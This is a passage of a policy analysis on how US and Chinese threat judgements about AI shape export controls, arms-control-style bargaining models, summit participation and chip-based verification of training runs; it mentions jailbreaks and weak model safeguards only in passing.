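An agency that infers intent from capability counts capability twice in Singer's formula, and this can contribute to a security dilemma. AI could make the problem worse because analysts can estimate how many chips a country has more easily than they can learn what its laboratories intend to do with them.

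There is only weak evidence of the same split in November 2026 between friendly presidents in Shenzhen and suspicious officials in Washington. Bessent's Treasury helped write the chip rule, and he was also the main American advocate of the agreement on military AI. He seems to have thought both steps served the United States.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a rival's form of government, which archives can't do because real rivals differ in many ways at once. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked about 760 British and 1,270 American adults to consider a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, along with facts such as its alliances and trade. In Britain, about 34 percent supported a strike on the country's nuclear sites if it was not a democracy, and 21 percent if it was.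 The American figures were about 53 and 42 percent. The form of government affected support in both countries, even when people knew about the weapons and the alliances.

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz varied a rival's use of AI. Americans were significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. This is the security dilemma in public opinion. Both studies asked ordinary citizens about weapons, so they are only indirect evidence of how a trade official would treat a language model. A closer test would vary the rival's regime, the size of its lead and its use of AI separately, because officials who think of China usually think of all three together.

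Officials' expectations about AI seem to matter as well. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises they ran at RAND, in which participants had to advise the US government after the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got there first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so people who were already hawkish may have been more inclined to believe in such an advantage.

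### Criteria that name no country

The European Commission tried to assess technologies without first singling out a rival country. In October 2023 it listed ten technology areas critical to the European Union's economic security and picked four, including AI and advanced semiconductors, for early risk assessments. It chose them on three grounds: how far a technology could transform the economy and enable other advances, the risk of combining its civilian and military uses, and the risk that it would be used to violate human rights.

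The first two grounds are about capability and the third is about conduct. None of them mentions a country, a form of government or an alliance, whereas American rules often start from a list of countries, such as D:5. A European official could in principle use the Commission's criteria to object to an American surveillance product, but an American official could not use the D:5 list to object to a French one.

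The difference between using neutral criteria and listing countries is smaller in practice. The Commission was deciding which technologies deserved attention, but someone still has to decide which buyers are dangerous. In 2023 the Dutch government began to require licences for exports of certain advanced chipmaking machines outside the European Union, without naming a target. By January 2024 it had partly revoked a licence for shipments to China. Neutral criteria do make it easier for a government to change its mind about a buyer, since it doesn't have to take a country off a list first. They also make decisions harder to predict, which exporters dislike.

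### Whether the evidence came first

If leaders create threats partly by declaring them, as Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argue, some declarations should come before the evidence or go well beyond it. The public record contains several of each, though officials may have had secret evidence to support them.

Washington became interested in talks after evidence emerged of what Claude Mythos Preview could do, so fear can lead to cooperation as well as refusal. The White House's accusation of distillation also followed evidence, though outsiders could not check Anthropic's counts.

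Most of the early bans on DeepSeek were about data, and a government can know where an app sends users' questions without testing the model. Governments could therefore have grounds for these bans about eight months before the first American tests. The later tests supported a different charge, that the models had weak safeguards, so they do not prove that the first governments were right.

China's summons to Nvidia is a clearer example, since the regulator published no evidence of a back door. Bessent also went beyond the public evidence when he blamed a Chinese model for the attacks on French refrigerators. The FBI's warning about the hacking tool ARTEX, published a day later, supported only a narrower claim. The American charges of "likely" Soviet test violations are worse, because the geological evidence against them was already available.

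The June order against Anthropic was initially based on evidence, the jailbreak, but it went beyond that evidence when Commerce shut out foreigners everywhere. Such an exceptional measure fits the theory of securitisation quite well. But much of the audience did not accept it, and the order ended within 18 days. Anthropic's offer of new safeguards probably did more to end it than the protests did, so the episode is only partly a failure of persuasion.

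The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask what evidence would challenge a claimed risk, and whether it would arrive in time to change course. Claims about safeguards do well on this test, because a laboratory can run the attacks again on the next model. A back door is harder to rule out, but engineers can examine the chip. The American presumption that any Chinese company may pass computing power to the army does badly, because a company could rent chips for ten years without helping the army and an official could still say that it might do so next year.

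## What threat judgements do to AI safety agreements

A government that fears a rival's AI has a reason to want limits on it. But the same fear makes the government demand more proof that the rival is complying, and makes it less willing to open its own laboratories to the rival's inspectors. Fear also influences which countries take part in the talks. The United States and China have never agreed to limit how capable their AI models may become, so most of the evidence on how such a deal might work comes from older arms control and from mathematical models.

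### Enough inspection, but not too much

Rival states rarely agree to limit arms, even though arming costs both sides money and they could often reach the same settlement without it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle is how much inspectors learn. A deal has to be open enough to catch cheating, but not so open that the inspecting state can use what it learns to attack or outdo the other. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but the paper responds that a state can show it is complying by letting inspectors in. With enough inspection, it wouldn't matter whether the rival was hostile, because the inspectors would catch a breach early.

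In their model, a state that could cheat compares the reward for complying with the gain from arming in secret. Leaving out the discount for time, it complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the most the deal can offer for good behaviour, G is what the new weapons would be worth compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. If S is 10, G is 40, λ is 10 percent and k is 1, the chance of detection must be at least 22 percent. If G is 80 instead, it must be at least 67 percent.

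Inspectors raise the chance of detection but also learn other things. The invented figures below show how this might work for a data centre.

| What inspectors may do | Chance of catching a breach | What their government could gain from the other things they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Look at satellite pictures | 10% | 0 |
| Count chips and measure electricity use | 30% | 4 |
| Read records of what the chips computed | 60% | 12 |
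| Examine the models and training data | 90% | 25 |

Suppose the inspecting government would keep to the deal as long as it could gain no more than 10 by exploiting what it learned. If the deal requires a 22 percent chance of detecting violations, counting chips is enough and keeps the possible gain within that limit. If it requires a 67 percent chance, inspectors have to examine the models, and their government could then gain far more than 10. In that case, no level of inspection can detect enough violations while keeping the gain within the limit.

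Threat judgements can narrow the range of inspections that both sides would accept. A government that thinks AI will decide who dominates the world demands more inspection, because it expects a cheater to gain enormously. If it also thinks its rival wants to cripple it, it will allow less inspection of its own AI. Beijing, for example, would refuse to let Americans count its chips if it believed that Washington would exploit even a small gain from doing so.

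Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three settings that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections so never reassured the world that his weapons programmes were over, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain feared inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it worried about Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

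The model may be too optimistic for AI because its monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never accuses an innocent state. American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" nuclear test violations for years based on a faulty correction for geology, and evidence about a secret training run could be at least as ambiguous. If false alarms are common, a state that complies may be punished anyway, which gives it less reason to comply.

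### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

How much inspection a deal needs, and how much the inspectors learn, depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones by the technology's physical form, how it is developed and where it is deployed. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. A deal needs closer inspection when military and civilian uses look alike. Inspectors also see more beyond what they came to check when the technology is widely used.

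| | Few uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Few obstacles to a deal, as with long-range missiles | Inspection is risky, but less of it is needed, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Inspection must be close, but states can bear it, as with nuclear technology | The "dead zone": drones, cyber weapons and space systems |

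They found that states had failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology in the dead zone. They rated the technologies from case studies, so another scholar might rate some of them differently. They also don't claim that technology alone determines whether states reach an agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe argue in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI belongs in the dead zone. The software that routes delivery drones can help direct a swarm of armed ones, and banks, hospitals and armies all use similar models. This overlap is their main objection to proposals for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors learn little about the host's tanks or submarines when they visit civilian nuclear plants, but inspectors who examined a general AI model might learn about the host's army, its industry and the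 trade secrets of its leading companies.

The argument is strongest against agreements that try to ban military AI without restricting civilian AI. An agreement could instead limit every training run above a certain size, so inspectors would not have to determine what a model was for. But both countries would give up civilian benefits too, and inspectors would still visit data centres that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets.

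### A cartel of AI powers

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can make AI easier to control by making military systems look different from civilian ones. They point out that Soviet and American space rockets once used much the same launch sites as long-range missiles. By the 1970s both countries had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while civilian rockets stayed above ground. This made the missiles much easier to recognise, although the decision had nothing to do with arms control.

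They propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to do something similar on purpose. Members would put a verifiable watermark in military AI, run it on special chips or separate networks, and require it to explain its decisions in terms auditors could follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI from members. The cartel would be modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on rules for their own exports and kept sensitive technology from India until 2008.

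Companies might join the scheme for commercial reasons. American chemical manufacturers faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention and they lost access to regulated markets. Governments also buy a great deal of AI and could refuse to buy from companies outside the scheme.

A watermark identifies a marked system as military, but a state can leave the mark off. To catch this, inspectors would have to look at supposedly civilian systems, which brings back the original problem. Vaynman and Volpe answer that a cartel is possible only if no member can keep a secret advantage for long, the advantage from cheating is limited, and the rules don't expose companies' private information. A government that expects the first country with superintelligence to rule the rest won't believe that the first two conditions hold. The proposal therefore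 suits today's military AI better than a race that either side thinks will be decisive.

### A deal between a leader and a laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper, examines whether the country ahead in a race could get the other to drop out of the most dangerous part in exchange for less dangerous technology. The idea was inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to get them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers added the promise of civilian technology to their draft after other countries complained that the treaty offered them nothing. Historians disagree about how much the United States meant it as a trade.

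In the model, two states collect AI discoveries, and one is ahead. Each discovery brings a benefit, but research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Eventually one discovery is a transformative AI, which rewards the state that reaches it first and harms the other. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

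In one example, each state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one. A leader working alone would need about 25 periods on average to reach it. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and causes accidents that lower each state's payoff by another 0.25 on average. By keeping to the deal, the laggard avoids losing 1.25 per period and still receives technology, but it gives up its chance of winning.

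The size of the gap decides whether both will accept:

- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it refuses, because it has a good chance of winning.
- If it is two behind, both accept.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because it expects to win anyway and would rather keep its technology.

The range is sometimes wider. A laggard that is far enough behind stops racing even without a deal if each ordinary discovery is worth little. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share technology with a distant laggard just to keep it from experimenting. Nothing stops the race when ordinary discoveries are very valuable.

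Paying the laggard to stop often works worse than sharing technology with it. If the leader offers only cash, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it may never agree. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can sometimes survive even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. It can do so when the transformative discovery is far off or accidents would do serious harm, because cheating is then not worthwhile.

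The model is hard to apply to the United States and China because the gap is measured in discoveries, and nobody knows how to count them. American and British testers have put leading open-weight Chinese models four to eight months behind. In the model's terms, that gap might be too small, too large or about right. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to measure the American lead as an open research question.

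The deal also requires the trailing state to let the leader reach transformative AI first and to accept the result. Beijing would be unlikely to agree if it expected permanent American domination. The nuclear treaty required less of most countries, partly because the superpowers already had nuclear weapons and many of the other countries had allies that promised to protect them.

### When both sides would rather be careful

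RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between careful and fast development, and it leaves out technology sharing. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B, which is smaller but still positive. A careful country facing a fast one has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. If either goes fast, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added danger of a catastrophe.

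Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20 percent. The table gives a country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| This country, and its rival | If c is 10 | If c is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 70 | 70 |
| Fast, careful | 78 | 63 |
| Careful, fast | 42 | 27 |
| Fast, fast | 60 | 45 |

When c is 10, going fast is better whatever the rival does. Both countries go fast and get 60, although both could have had 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful would not hold without something that changed the payoffs. When c is 25, a country does best by being careful if its rival is careful, and by going fast if its rival goes fast. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. The result turns on whether

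(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by racing ahead of a careful rival, here 0.3 × 60, or 18. If this gain exceeds the loss from the added danger, the countries are in the dilemma.

Even if the two countries escape the dilemma, they may not both be careful, because each has to believe that the other will be. With these payoffs, a country should be careful only if the chance that its rival will be careful is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c. When c is 25, this threshold is 18 ÷ 25, or 72 percent. If the country values winning more and raises A to 120, the threshold rises to 96 percent. A judgement that AI will be decisive can therefore prevent an agreement even between governments that both fear a catastrophe.

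The two countries also have to agree on how great the danger is. If Beijing rates it at 10 and Washington rates it at 25, Beijing goes fast, and Washington is then better off going fast too. Talks about the risks could help even if they produce no rules. In Geneva in 2024, the two delegations' views of the danger were still far apart.

In practice, countries make this choice repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues add a version in which AGI may not arrive for many rounds. If each country sticks to one strategy throughout, being careful is stable when

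((1 − n) / n) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where n is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns in the meantime if both are careful, and F is what it earns by going fast alone. With a cost of 10, the term in square brackets is 8. If n is 90 percent, being careful must earn at least about 0.9 more per round than going fast. If n is 50 percent, it must earn 8 more. That is a demanding condition, since a company that releases products faster will usually earn more from them, not less.

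The threat of retaliation may keep two countries to a safety agreement. If both will race forever once either breaks it, they may stay careful as long as AGI is far off and they are better off when both are careful than in an all-out race. But the threat works only if each country can find out what the other is doing.

A bigger prize makes both countries race in RAND's model, but in Stafford and Trager's it can make a deal possible, because the leader becomes more anxious to keep the laggard out and has something to offer it. Officials who believe that AI will be decisive could therefore conclude either that they must race or that they must bargain. The American chip controls and the separate talks on AI have so far given China little reason to bargain, since Washington has not proposed to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous research.

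### Who gets a seat

Threat judgements also affect which governments take part. At the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that left out China discussed with companies how states should test new models.

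| Forum | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | A shared view of the risks |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Shared intentions on safety, innovation and inclusion |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024 | Member | Not a member | Joint work on testing models |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
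| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary cooperation on the benefits of AI and on trustworthy systems |

The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China created a counterpart in 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to represent its research institutions internationally.

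China signed general statements but was absent from work that dealt more directly with the models. This fits the view that testing reveals secrets, but threat judgements don't explain every absence or refusal. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement while its vice-president, JD Vance, was attacking excessive regulation. Britain, which had invited China to Bletchley, also refused. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

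A network without China can share more sensitive tests, because its members are mostly allies. But it can't agree on safeguards for Chinese open-weight models, which people download in all the member countries. The Chinese companies that publish these models are not represented in the network, and their government has no part in writing the methods other countries use to evaluate them. Cai's demand that China not have to accept American test results as an international standard is partly a complaint about this exclusion.

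A United Nations advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance that every member state can join. The panel reviews evidence on AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate, but cannot tell governments what to do. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

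The UN process gives smaller states a voice and a source of evidence that doesn't depend on American or Chinese testers. It is a poor place to negotiate inspections of frontier data centres, because companies in a few countries own nearly all of them, and one of those countries rejects a central UN role. A shared account of the dangers could still help Washington and Beijing, because in RAND's model, two countries that disagree about how much harm a catastrophe would do may both race even though one would prefer not to.

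### Whether a lead or trust must come first

Some supporters of export controls think the United States should build a clear lead before negotiating. Amodei's 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies also included sharing AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. VOA reported that Chris McGuire thinks the US-China relationship may support little beyond the September results, with China close enough to believe it can catch up. His view doesn't settle whether a larger lead would make talks easier.

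Stafford and Trager's model partly supports this view. A laggard that is too close to the leader will not stop racing, so a larger gap can make it more willing to deal. But the leader then has less reason to offer anything. Americans who expect to negotiate from a commanding lead have to explain why a future president would still want a deal. The best answer is that accidents in China could hurt Americans however far behind China was. In the model, the harm from accidents makes a leader that is far ahead willing to share with the laggard.

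A growing lead could also frighten Beijing into sabotage before the negotiations began.

Critics of the controls argue that denying China technology destroys the trust an agreement would need. Xiao's advice to avoid new restrictions before talks reflects this view, though the Shenzhen agreement suggests that simple promises can survive such restrictions. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that a well-inspected deal doesn't need trust. A 2021 article in War on the Rocks concludes that arms control is possible when relations are tense as well as when they are good. In a later book, Vaynman finds that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can lead states that expected deception to risk an agreement with intensive inspections.

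Denying China chips does more harm to inspection itself. An inspector who counted chips in a Chinese data centre might find Nvidia chips that had arrived illegally, and Beijing would expect him to tell the US Commerce Department. Chinese companies therefore have a reason to hide computing power that they might otherwise declare. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreigners can't count using Nvidia's sales records. Washington did similar harm to inspection when it refused to send the Soviet Union a seismograph.

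Export controls can help an agreement if Washington is willing to relax them in exchange for safety commitments. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Regular chip licences meet those conditions better than a single payment. But the terms for selling the H200 to China did not cover how Chinese companies test their models or prevent accidents, so Washington made a concession without getting a safety commitment in return.

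Mueller also warns that reputations change slowly and that suspicious governments pay more attention to actions than to words. A short pause in new controls would probably not convince Beijing that Washington had stopped trying to stay ahead. A pause might still be worthwhile before negotiating inspections, which require each side to let the other see something valuable. The record of 2026 suggests that states can agree on promises and incident notices without first having a commanding lead or much trust.

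### What better verification could change

The most useful verification methods would raise the chance of catching a breach while revealing little else to the inspector. In the data-centre example, a method that caught 70 percent of breaches and revealed only the number of chips would make the demanding agreement possible. It could also make a country sure enough of its rival's restraint to be careful itself, as RAND's model requires.

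Computing power is the most promising thing to check. Large training runs need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a supply chain that passes through a few companies. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a system with three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can check later.
2. The developer keeps records of its training runs and uses them to show which run produced a given snapshot. Inspectors can have part of the run repeated to see whether the result matches.
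3. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If a forbidden run used a fraction f of the declared chips, and each of those chips held evidence of it, the chance that a random sample of s chips would include at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)^s

If the run used 5 percent of the chips, inspecting a sample of 59 chips would detect it about 95 percent of the time. This is true whether the country has declared 100,000 chips or a million, so inspections could stay fairly small. Shavit also designed the system to keep the developer's models and data confidential.

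Engineers would still have to build the system and protect it from tampering, and putting it in the chips would create a political problem. A function that records a chip's activity and reports it to a foreign government resembles what China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of hiding in the H20. Beijing would be unlikely to accept one in an American chip that only Americans had examined, and Washington would be just as unlikely to accept one from Huawei. Developing the design in public, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for verification tools in general, would let each side look for hidden functions. Equipment outside the chips could instead record their electricity use or the traffic between them. This would be easier to trust but would reveal less about what the chips computed.

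Undeclared chips are a bigger gap, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know exist. The middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If they were all as powerful as the H800 and worked together in one place, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 20 hours. Smugglers' customers are scattered, so this overstates the danger, but inspectors could still miss a lot of computing power. Tracking new chips from the factory would help more each year as the old, untracked ones wore out.

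A limit on computing power also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, after three years a developer could stay within a fixed limit and train a model that would originally have needed eight times that limit. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly, and each change could restart the dispute over who gained more. Distillation adds to the problem because it gives a developer some of a larger model's ability without repeating that model's training.

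Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the world to build what they call an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development. They favour an eventual halt because they think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, a claim many other researchers dispute. But they argue that governments should have the ability to halt development even if they haven't decided to use it. They leave some questions open, including which chips governments would have to monitor during a halt and how to check that known chips were not being used to violate it.

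Washington and Beijing could work on such tools without agreeing to any limit. For example, they could test a chip-counting method at one commercial data centre in each country, much as Washington and Moscow tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions in 1988. Inspectors would learn something about the two sites, but much less than they would by examining the models. The 1988 tests helped two treaties through the Senate 14 years or more after they were signed, so even after a successful trial, it might be a long time before a treaty used the method.
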